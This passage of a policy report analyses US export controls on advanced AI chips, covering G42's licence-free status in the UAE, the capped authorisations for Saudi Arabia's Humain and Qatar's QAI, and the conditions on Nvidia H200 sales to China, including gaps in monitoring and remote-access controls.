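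These descriptions are too general to show how well the system works. To prevent diversion, it would have to check the chips in the building against delivery records and control who can remove hardware. To prevent forbidden remote access, it would have to identify who owns each customer, limit what that customer can reach, and keep logs that G42's own staff cannot alter without detection.

It is also unclear who audits the system. "Approved" could mean that US officials read a plan, or that they visited the site and tested whether a forbidden customer could get an account. Microsoft has audit rights from 2024, but these may not cover chips that G42 later bought for its own use. The January 2025 standards would have required a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor, but BIS never enforced them.

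The State Department has given some support to G42's account. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the department's statement on a meeting of 26 March 2026, in which it called the environment "already operational" and promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". This support comes from outside G42, but a diplomatic statement is a weak substitute for an audit report.

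US officials have also discussed a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let them confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of US export rules. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build it. He called it unprecedented and suggested that other members of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, might adopt it. The system was probably not yet running when a later State Department statement described G42 and its US partners as still "exploring" it, although TNW treats G42 as having already built it in February.

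If it works, this system could be more useful than a twice-yearly report, because officials could ask about a suspicious customer while the customer was still online. But it would depend on the data G42 feeds into it, and shell companies would be as much of a problem as they are for customer lists.

In February 2026 G42 also announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" as part of Pax Silica. The Senate Democrats object that G42 could shape the standards to suit its own future chip purchases. The worry is reasonable, though a data centre operator has practical knowledge that the government needs. The conflict of interest would matter less if US officials could reject G42's proposals and test the result themselves.

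### The July 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the UAE's new status on 10 July 2026. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's position as a Major Defense Partner, its support for US security interests, including Operation Epic Fury against Iran, and its commitment to preventing diversion and misuse. BIS added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Some of these reasons have little to do with whether a data centre is secure, since a country that is a valuable military ally and a large investor can still have companies that check their customers badly.

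In the legal text, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, to A:5. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* calls this an odd fit because the UAE belongs to none of the four traditional international export control regimes. The firm's explanation is that BIS trusts most A:5 countries as a whole but vets particular recipients in the UAE.

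Leaving D:4 would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept it for the UAE, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). An exporter can skip the licence only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and every end user are listed in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740. The validated end user questionnaire is a separate document, Supplement No. 8 to Part 748.

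| Approved recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

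*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) confirms that G42 and its cloud computing business, Core42, do not qualify for Strategic Trade Authorization. This licence exception lets exporters send certain military and dual-use goods if they meet conditions such as certification and record-keeping. The approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees, so other Emirati state companies cannot use it to get chips.

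BIS expected the whole rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving $950 in paperwork costs. But one approval can cover a very large order, as G42's did in November 2025, so eliminating even a few applications can let tens of thousands of chips go unreviewed.

In the July text, BIS relied on the worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which it removed in November 2026, to cover the most powerful chips. For the weaker chips in 3A090.b, it named the UAE in the licence requirement. An exporter would need to check the current § 742.6 to know whether a UAE recipient outside the list needs a licence.

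### How other companies can join the list

Another company in the UAE can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, as Steppe would. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS must tell the company the result within five days and, if the answer is yes, start adding it to the list.

This is much faster than the certification scheme and involves fewer people. That scheme's committee includes the Departments of Defense and Energy, and every member has to agree. Here, the Secretary of Commerce decides, and neither department has a stated role. A month may be enough to review a well-known company that already has a compliance system, but it leaves little time to visit a new applicant's sites, trace its shareholders and investigate its customers.

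The published criteria are also broad. BIS decides case by case, considering US security and foreign policy, the applicant's ability to comply with the rules, and its past compliance. BIS gives these criteria in its discussion of Strategic Trade Authorization and offers no separate test for chips. An applicant cannot tell from these criteria whether a Chinese minority shareholder, a history of using Huawei equipment or a Chinese customer would disqualify it.

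### Security conditions

The July rule contains no security standard for companies that receive chips without a licence. BIS did not require G42 to submit a customer list, keep its Regulated Technology Environment running, report twice a year or admit inspectors. It did not limit the number of chips, and it left the address column of its own list blank for G42 and Core42. Steppe, by contrast, could use its chips only at sites BIS had approved.

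BIS warns that being on the list does not override the end-use and end-user controls in part 744 of the EAR, and Morgan Lewis adds that the bans on evasion and on knowingly assisting a violation still apply. If G42 resold a server to a company on the Entity List, its own approval would not be a defence. However, these rules do not require a data centre to collect the evidence that would reveal prohibited transactions.

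Just Security concludes that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions that the Commerce Department placed on earlier shipments, and that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments. Morgan Lewis expects the earlier compliance frameworks to continue to shape what the US government demands. Both could be right, because G42 may well keep its compliance system so that BIS will renew its status, and it may have made private promises to US officials. But breaking a private promise, unlike breaking a licence condition, does not automatically violate export law, and outsiders cannot check whether the promise is being kept.

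BIS's remaining leverage is its power to change the list. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the arrangement is purely administrative and that the United States can revise it quickly. But the threat of a change weakens once a data centre has the chips it needs, as it does with validated status.

### Becoming a US company

G42's and Core42's approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its introduction to the rule, BIS says that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply to keep their status. The regulation itself includes the expiry date but not this condition, so G42 would be wise to get written notice from BIS even if it became a U.S. company.

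Morgan Lewis points out that BIS does not define what it means to become a US company. G42 could register a new parent company in Delaware, which would be cheap and might leave Sheikh Tahnoon and the other current owners in control. Moving the headquarters would bring more executives and records within reach of US courts. Selling a majority of the shares to Americans would do the most to make G42 a US company, but a shareholder agreement could still leave important decisions in Abu Dhabi.

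Just Security says Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42. On 4 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW's account of the report says that a new US-based vehicle was another option, and that G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* says that two days earlier Bloomberg had revealed separate talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors.

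G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, as well as the Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala. A controlling American owner would be easier to hold to account in US courts, but as with any US-owned data centre, American control would work best with the monitoring that the July rule leaves out.

G42's approval is also much shorter than the time needed to build a data centre. It lasts nine months, while a 100-megawatt site in the UAE took about 22 months on average before the war, according to Just Security. This gives G42 a strong reason to buy as many chips as it can before the April deadline, which is a problem if BIS hopes to use that deadline to influence the company's behaviour.

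### Can an inspector count the racks?

Supporters of the UAE deals argue that diversion is easy to detect because modern AI chips come in large, heavy server racks. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made this argument in 2025. It is a good answer to the fear that someone will smuggle the chips out by hand. Nvidia's GB300 system holds 72 AI processors in one rack, so G42's 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks, which an inspector could count in an afternoon.

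A full campus of 1.75 million chips would have more than 24,000 racks, but an inspector could check a random sample. If the operator had emptied 1% of the racks and left the cabinets standing, an inspector who opened 300 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one empty rack. The inspector would also need to check serial numbers, because the operator could refill the emptied racks with older hardware.

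The argument is fairly strong against large-scale diversion, provided that someone counts the chips. BIS says it has an export control officer presence in the UAE and works closely with the local authorities. But the July rule sets no inspection schedule, and chips can go missing before they reach the data centre.

War has made it harder to account for chips. Just Security reports that Iranian drones and missiles struck data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March 2026. After an attack, an operator could report undamaged chips as destroyed and sell them. Investigators could check the wreckage, but that is much harder than counting racks in a working building.

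### Who runs the sites and who uses the chips

Another argument for the deals is that American companies will run the sites and use most of the computing power. The May 2025 terms support this, and Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* also expects American customers to use and sell the computing power from G42's facility. An American operator has a reputation to protect and its own compliance staff, and it can notice things that an occasional inspector would miss.

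But this protection applies only to the campus. In its July approval of G42, BIS did not require the company to put its chips there or let an American partner manage them. G42 could install licence-free chips in another building in the UAE and choose the customers itself. By contrast, the eight US companies on the list answer to US authorities wherever they build.

The critics' strongest objection is that Chinese companies could use the chips remotely. Counting racks would not detect this, since all 490 would still be there if a Chinese company rented ten of them. The licence exemption requires every end user to be on the approved list, but this may not exclude a remote tenant. BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export, and a tenant who logs in from abroad never receives the chips, so G42 could plausibly argue that it is the only end user.

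Before July, licence conditions could limit who used the chips remotely. Just Security warned soon after the rule came out that these limits on Chinese access had disappeared along with the licences. The November 2026 rule partly fills the gap by restricting large-scale computing for Chinese-owned customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes this as greater scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. G42 still has to identify its customers to apply the restriction, so the restriction depends on the quality of G42's checks.

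### Would the UAE buy Chinese chips instead?

Supporters also say that if Washington refuses to sell, the UAE will turn to Chinese suppliers, and the United States will lose revenue and influence over G42. This is more believable because G42 used Huawei equipment before 2024 and gave it up to get American technology. That exchange also shows that the United States can use chip sales to change how a company behaves.

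The threat is weaker for the most advanced chips. Lawfare notes that export controls on chipmaking tools limit the number and quality of chips that Chinese companies can produce. The UAE could probably buy some Chinese chips for less demanding work, but it would struggle to fill a five-gigawatt campus with them. Washington can therefore ask for more than it did in July, such as regular inspections, without driving G42 away.

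By contrast, Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, told Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, that the July decision would improve security and that some of the commentary on it was inaccurate. He has an obvious interest in the rule, but his position is defensible, because a company that expects steady access to American chips has more reason to protect the relationship than one that expects to be refused. The argument would be stronger if G42 had to prove its compliance to keep its access.

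### Military and surveillance use

The July rule approves the Emirati defence ministry and armed forces by name, so their use of AI chips is not in itself a violation. Some uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, can still need a licence under part 744. Ordinary military planning or domestic surveillance might be legal under US export rules and still harm people.

Besides the allegation about Xiao's former app, the Senate Democrats cite reports that the UAE supplied weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan's civil war. Neither allegation shows that anyone has misused American AI chips, and the Sudan reports concern the Emirati state rather than G42. Still, both allegations suggest that BIS should ask what government customers intend to do with the computing power. The validated end user questionnaire covers intended uses, but the UAE's government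 agencies received approval as a group in July.

### MGX and the Trump family

BIS also wrote in July that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment firm, for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. MGX is not on the approved list, and Morgan Lewis notes that its transactions still need individual review. BIS therefore plans to use its discretion in MGX's favour, but it did not explain why.

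*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) calls MGX state-backed, while the Senate Democrats say Sheikh Tahnoon owns and controls it. In 2025, MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. World Liberty Financial, a company with ties to the Trump family, issues the token and can earn interest on the dollars that back it. The Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% return would bring in $80 million a year, with the Trump family entitled to about $30 million of it.

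Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon had already agreed to a more direct payment of $500 million for 49% of World Liberty. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. At least $31 million reportedly went to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

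The Democrats suggest that the UAE may have paid for favourable policies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule. At the February hearing, Helberg rejected the suggestion. He said it wrongly assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, since the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

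The timing alone does not show whether the World Liberty deal influenced the chip approval. The Biden administration had already supported Microsoft's partnership with G42, and G42 waited ten months after the deal for its first large chip approval. Humain received approval for the same number of chips on the same day, which suggests a wider Gulf policy. The special sentence about MGX is harder to explain as part of such a policy, because it singles out one firm whose business had benefited the president's family and gives no security reason for doing so.

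The financial ties are a problem for trust-based access even if they did not influence the decision. BIS used broad criteria, published no security assessment of G42 and gave a member of the president's cabinet the final say on new applicants. Congress, competing companies and other governments that want similar access could therefore be unable to tell an honest decision from a corrupt one.

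## Saudi Arabia and Qatar: fixed numbers of chips under negotiated terms

Saudi Arabia and Qatar have a stricter arrangement than G42, which can currently buy as many advanced chips as it wants without a licence. Each government negotiates an agreement with Washington, and the Commerce Department authorises up to a fixed number of chips for a national company if the company meets certain security terms. G42 was under the same kind of arrangement from November 2025 until the July 2026 rule.

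### Humain's promises about China

Humain is the AI company of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build data centres of up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. Humain still needed US permission to import them. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that some officials in the Trump administration feared that computing power in the Gulf could benefit China's military.

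Fortune (2025) mentioned that Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defence technology, and that the oil company Aramco has talked openly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The defence agreements are more worrying, because if Aramco runs a DeepSeek model on Saudi servers, Aramco uses the chips and DeepSeek gets no computing power.

In October 2025 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given US officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). That promise was easier to keep than G42's, because G42 had to remove Huawei equipment it was already using, while Humain was a few months old and probably had little to remove.

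The promise also partly repeats existing US restrictions. When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* explains that the guidance effectively prohibits anyone, American or not, from using, buying or servicing several Ascend models. The promise therefore adds most for equipment the guidance does not cover, such as switches and storage.

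Humain is not publicly known to have promised anything about Chinese customers, though it may have done so privately, since Amin described only one of the guarantees. The public promise does not restrict remote access, because a data centre full of American equipment can still rent its chips to a Chinese company.

### The November 2025 authorisation

On 19 November 2025, during a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince, the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 to buy advanced chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* limits each company to "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The word "equivalent" suggests that the limit applies to computing power, so a company could buy more chips if they were weaker.

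The department made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements, and said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. This wording suggests that BIS was still working out some details at the time of the announcement. Hawkins reports that the wider agreements with the two governments include terms against diverting technology to adversaries, but the people who described the agreements would not discuss the specific conditions on the chips.

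The Middle East Institute has asked the department to publish the requirements, so that chipmakers and data centre operators know what they have to meet. There is a fair argument for keeping detailed security plans secret, because they would help a thief, but it doesn't extend to basic facts such as how often BIS inspects, who audits the company and which customers the company must refuse. BIS published much more than this in its January 2025 standards for certified data centres.

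The negotiations covered investment as well as security. During the same visit, the two countries signed a Strategic AI Partnership, which Middle East AI News' *US approves Blackwells for G42, HUMAIN; US-Saudi summit news* describes as linking easier chip exports to new Saudi investment in the US technology industry.

### What Humain has received and what it wants

Some chips have arrived. Humain has opened a cloud service in Saudi Arabia that runs on Nvidia's B300 chips, and the Ministry of Commerce uses it for work such as inspections and fraud detection, according to Middle East AI News. Humain says the cluster is more than 90% utilised but has not said how many of the 35,000 chips it has received.

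In August 2026 Humain also switched on systems with MI355X chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports the companies' announcement that the systems serve customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". Humain therefore already has foreign customers, though it did not name them. It is unclear whether the AMD chips count towards the 35,000. They should if BIS is limiting Humain's total computing power, but the department's statement does not make clear whether it is.

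In October Humain announced a further 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), which relies partly on reporting by *The National*, gives the breakdown:

- about 6,000 B300 chips in a first phase of 14 megawatts, beginning in late 2026
- about 21,000 chips from the next generation, Vera Rubin, in a second phase of 70 megawatts planned for mid-2027
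- 50 of those 70 megawatts for an unnamed US customer and 20 for Humain's own cloud

These 27,000 chips appear to fit within Humain's limit of 35,000, but that depends on how BIS counts them. If it counted one Vera Rubin chip as two GB300s, the second phase alone would count as 42,000 chips. Humain would then need another authorisation, and no later one is publicly known.

It will certainly need one for its larger plans. Humain and Elon Musk have announced a 500-megawatt data centre, which would need about 250,000 chips by the Middle East Institute's estimate of roughly 500,000 per gigawatt. Humain has also said it may deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, though some would go to the United States and need no export licence.

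Humain wants many times the number of chips it has, and each increase needs a decision from the U.S. government. This gives BIS a kind of leverage over Humain that it mostly lacks over G42 until April 2027.

Hancock (2026) spoke to two analysts for *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said the Gulf deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive his departure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to focus more on compliance and end-use checks. Huang has since returned to the job, so Winter-Levy's prediction may no longer hold.

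### Qatar's 300,000 chips

The agreement with Qatar is much larger. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (23 November 2026) says the department has agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that US companies operate in Qatar. QAI's share is almost three times Humain's allowance.

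The department says that the deal includes "rigorous security requirements" covering physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, and that BIS will monitor compliance. This is more informative than the 2025 statement, which did not mention remote access or customers, but it still doesn't say what the requirements are. For example, the remote access terms could forbid every Chinese-owned customer, or allow small ones and require QAI to report them.

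| | Humain, November 2025 | Qatar, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | 100,000 chips for QAI and 200,000 for US-operated data centres |
| Period | Not published | Through 2028 |
| Subjects of the security terms | Security and reporting | Physical access, remote access and customer checks |
| Text of the security terms | Not published | Not published |
| Monitoring | By BIS, with no published schedule | By BIS, with no published schedule |
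| Penalties for a breach | Not published | Not published |

The announcement also doesn't define "advanced chip". The Humain limit is defined relative to a specific chip, the GB300. If the Qatari limit is a plain count, QAI could get far more computing power by buying its 100,000 chips in 2028 than by buying them now. The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule avoided this problem because BIS measured them in TPP.

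It is also unclear whether US companies will own the data centres for the American share of the chips or only operate them. The department writes that they will operate them, while Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones report, says they will own them. The department's wording is the better guide to its own deal, but operation is a looser requirement than ownership. A Qatari state fund could own the building and the chips and hire an American company to run them. If that contract ended, Qatar would hold more chips than QAI's 100,000, unless the agreement prevents this.

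As in Saudi Arabia, the chips were part of a broader deal. The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reports that Qatar and the United States also signed a memorandum on critical minerals. The Commerce Department's announcement cites a $1.2 trillion economic partnership from May 2025 and a US trade surplus with Qatar.

### What a cap can and cannot do

Like the caps in the AI Diffusion Rule, the caps on Humain and QAI limit the damage if vetting fails. Even if Humain turned out to be completely dishonest, the United States would lose control of at most the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. BIS can also easily check compliance with a cap by adding up the deliveries in Nvidia's and AMD's sales records, without relying on Humain's word.

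The damage could still be serious. Even if Humain's 35,000 chips were each only as fast as an H100, which is considerably slower than a GB300, together they could finish the training run of 10²⁵ operations described earlier in about four days, allowing for time lost waiting for data. A forbidden customer that rented a tenth of them could finish it in about six weeks.

Humain could allow this without exceeding its cap, because the cap limits how many chips the company has and doesn't restrict who uses them or for what. The cap therefore does very little to prevent remote access or misuse. Preventing those depends on the security terms, which are the unpublished part of both deals.

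A small first allowance also lets BIS watch how a company behaves before it approves more. The Saudi arrangement could work like this, since 35,000 chips are a modest start for a company that wants several hundred thousand. In Qatar, the department committed to the full 300,000 from the start. It may plan to release them in stages as QAI and the US operators pass inspections, which would keep most of the benefit. If it does not, QAI could receive all its chips before BIS has learned much about it.

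### A national company and an American one in the same country

Qatar's deal reserves twice as many chips for US-operated data centres as for QAI, which suggests that Washington considers American operators safer. It also favoured American operators in the UAE, where BIS approved projects by Microsoft and Oracle before it approved any Emirati company, according to Hawkins.

The operator's nationality probably matters fairly little to the risk of diversion. Both kinds of data centre would be in Qatar, rely on Qatari police and customs officers, and need the Qatari government's consent before US officials could inspect them. An American manager might report a missing rack sooner, but an inspector can count the racks just as easily at a QAI site.

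The difference is larger when something goes wrong, because US courts have jurisdiction over an American operator. Punishing QAI would mean cutting off a state-owned company in a country that hosts a major US air base. The Commerce Department might well hesitate to do that, especially over a violation it could not prove in public.

QAI is also more exposed to pressure from its own government than an American operator would be. A Qatari ministry that wanted computing time for surveillance could ask QAI, which the state already owns. An American operator could refuse, or at least insist on a court order, although it would still need the government's goodwill to stay in the country.

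But an American operator can be just as wrong about who its customers are. BIS seems to recognise this, since Microsoft's Brad Smith said the company had to meet "very strict conditions" for its chips in the UAE. An American operator without such conditions could be riskier than a national company that follows them carefully.

Humain's October plan combines the two models. At the planned ratio of chips to megawatts, the unnamed US customer would use about 15,000 Vera Rubin chips in Saudi Arabia. If that customer rents the whole cluster, a forbidden tenant would have little room, and the customer would notice if part of its computing power disappeared. But Humain's staff might still control the building and the network, so the arrangement needs rules for both companies.

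### Pax Silica

Qatar reached its chip deal eight days after signing a Pax Silica declaration on protecting AI technology. The United States leads this coalition, which it launched in December 2025 to strengthen supply chains for semiconductors, critical minerals and energy. G42 has also been active in the coalition.

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Saudi Arabia did not sign.

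The pact's commitments are light. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and need protection, and a proposal for five working groups on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the pact imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Signatories agree to cooperate, but not to inspect data centres or refuse particular customers.

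Membership also does not seem to decide who gets chips. Humain received its authorisation before Pax Silica existed, and the Commerce Department did not mention the coalition when it announced the Qatar deal. The clearest case is Singapore, which signed the declaration on 15 November and was on the list when BIS's new licence requirement for countries with a risk of diversion took effect four days later. Membership may still help a government informally, because its officials meet the Americans who negotiate these deals.

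### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to sell the whole "stack" of American AI abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Groups of US-led companies propose a package for a particular country or region, and the government can support the packages it selects, for example with loans and diplomacy.

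The order places most of the obligations on the companies that make the proposals. They have to describe the security of their systems and comply with US export controls, including BIS's policies on end users. A foreign partner's commitments come mainly from its contracts with these companies. If a package includes chips that need a licence, BIS still has to approve them.

The programme could nevertheless affect how BIS uses its discretion. It is run by the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, so officials who want to show strong export sales work alongside officials who may have to block some of them. In its November 2025 statement on Humain and G42, the department promised to monitor compliance and to keep supporting exports of the American AI stack to Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

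## Conditional sales of the H200 chip to China

The Gulf deals involve governments that Washington considers partners, and most of the deals' security terms are secret. Washington distrusts China itself, but since January 2026 BIS has been willing to approve some sales there under published conditions.

The main chip involved is Nvidia's H200, which came out in 2023. It belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 and does arithmetic at the same speed, but has more and faster memory. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it and that the US government would take a 25% cut. Nvidia had previously made weaker versions of its Hopper chips for China. California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* notes that this would be the first time it could sell unmodified Hopper chips there.

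### From presumed denial to case-by-case review

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory, often limits how fast a trained model can produce text.

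The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS gives as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above that chip's specifications. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both limits.

The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still presumes denial for shipments directly from there to China. It also presumes denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. Alibaba would therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Kuala Lumpur, even though US officials would probably find the Malaysian one easier to inspect.

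An applicant that wants case-by-case review has to supply a set of certifications or commit to supplying them before export. Otherwise, BIS goes back to presuming denial.

### The conditions

The rule contains little about penalties, so the last column of the table is mostly based on BIS's general powers. An exporter that knowingly gives a false certification breaks US export law, and the Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation.

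| Condition | Who vouches for it | Who could detect a breach | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip is on sale in the United States and stays under both performance limits | Exporter | Testing lab | BIS blocks the shipment |
| Exports do not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US users | Exporter, with supporting data | US customers with late orders; the factory | BIS refuses or revokes licences |
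| China and Macau receive at most half of what US customers have received | Exporter, with sales figures | BIS, from sales and shipping records | BIS refuses further licences |
| A US lab tests every shipment | Lab | BIS, by having another lab repeat the test | BIS disqualifies the lab |
| No military, weapons or blacklisted users | Exporter, relying on the buyer | US intelligence agencies; an informant | BIS cuts off or blacklists the buyer |
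| The buyer checks its customers and blocks forbidden remote users | Buyer, through the exporter | The buyer's own staff | BIS cuts off or blacklists the buyer |
| Forbidden users get no access to models trained on the chips | Buyer, through the exporter | Almost nobody outside the buyer | BIS cuts off or blacklists the buyer |
| The site is physically secure | Exporter, relying on the buyer | A visitor to the site | BIS refuses further licences |
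| The importer pays a 25% tariff | Importer | US customs officers | Customs demands the duty and can add penalties |

### What BIS can check at home

BIS can check some of these conditions without leaving the United States. The simplest is the volume limit. For each product, the total computing power a company has shipped to China and Macau since the product first went on sale cannot exceed half the total it has shipped to US customers over the same period. If US customers had received two million H200s, Nvidia could send one million to China. The count never resets, so several years of US sales can support a large burst of exports. AMD's sales do not count against Nvidia's allowance.

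BIS mentions only in its introduction to the rule that the chip must already be on sale in the United States, but the volume limit has much the same effect. A chip designed for China alone would have no US sales, so its limit, which is half of US sales, would be zero.

The supply condition is harder to judge. Exports must not delay any existing or new US order for the exporter's advanced chips, and a customer whose order was late would notice and complain. But the exporter must also certify that its Chinese orders won't use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. Only Nvidia and TSMC are likely to know what a production line would have made instead.

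The independent test is the strictest of the conditions. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, be free of Chinese control and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It picks a sample from each shipment and measures the chips' computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another. The test would catch a company that shipped a stronger chip under a weaker label, but critics of the sales mostly worried about what Chinese companies would do with correctly labelled chips.

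### What depends on the buyer

The exporter confirms that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It also confirms that no company on the Entity List is involved or will get remote access, which protects only against companies BIS has already listed. Shepardson and Freifeld report that in July 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks criticised the Commerce Department for adding no Chinese company to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

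If the buyer is a cloud company, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote customers that are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or have a parent company there. Being on the list does not disqualify a customer. A Chinese cloud company can rent H200s to a Chinese start-up, as long as it discloses the start-up and the start-up is not a military or blacklisted user. Such a user could still rent chips through a shell company, as it could under the certification scheme, and US investigators would find it much harder to trace the shell company's owners if it were registered in China.

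The cloud company and its customers also must not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. This condition is unusual because it restricts the models trained on the chips as well as the chips themselves. Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download them, including a military laboratory. Read literally, the condition would forbid a cloud company from publishing a model it had trained on H200s without BIS's agreement. BIS could easily see that a model had been published, but it would struggle to prove which chips were used to train it, since the large Chinese companies also own other Nvidia chips.

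BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. Its methods are limited inside China, because US officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a data centre. The January rule also does not require the buyer to admit inspectors, report its customers twice a year or tell BIS when its ownership changes, all of which Steppe, the imaginary data centre in Kazakhstan, would have had to do under the 2024 scheme. As written, the rule therefore requires less continuing evidence from a buyer in China than the 2024 scheme required from one in Kazakhstan, a country BIS trusts more. BIS may require more in individual licences, and Nvidia has said that its approvals came with strict conditions.

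A Chinese company may also be unable to keep its promises. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so an executive who sincerely promised to keep the army off the company's servers might have no lawful way to refuse it access. If the army gained access, BIS could stop future deliveries and put the company on the Entity List, but it could not recover the chips. The exporter could reasonably argue that the buyer had deceived it.

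### The 25% tariff

The January rule does not mention the government's 25% cut. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the government collects it through a tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States before going on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxes the chips as imports. Routing the chips through the United States also lets the lab test them there.

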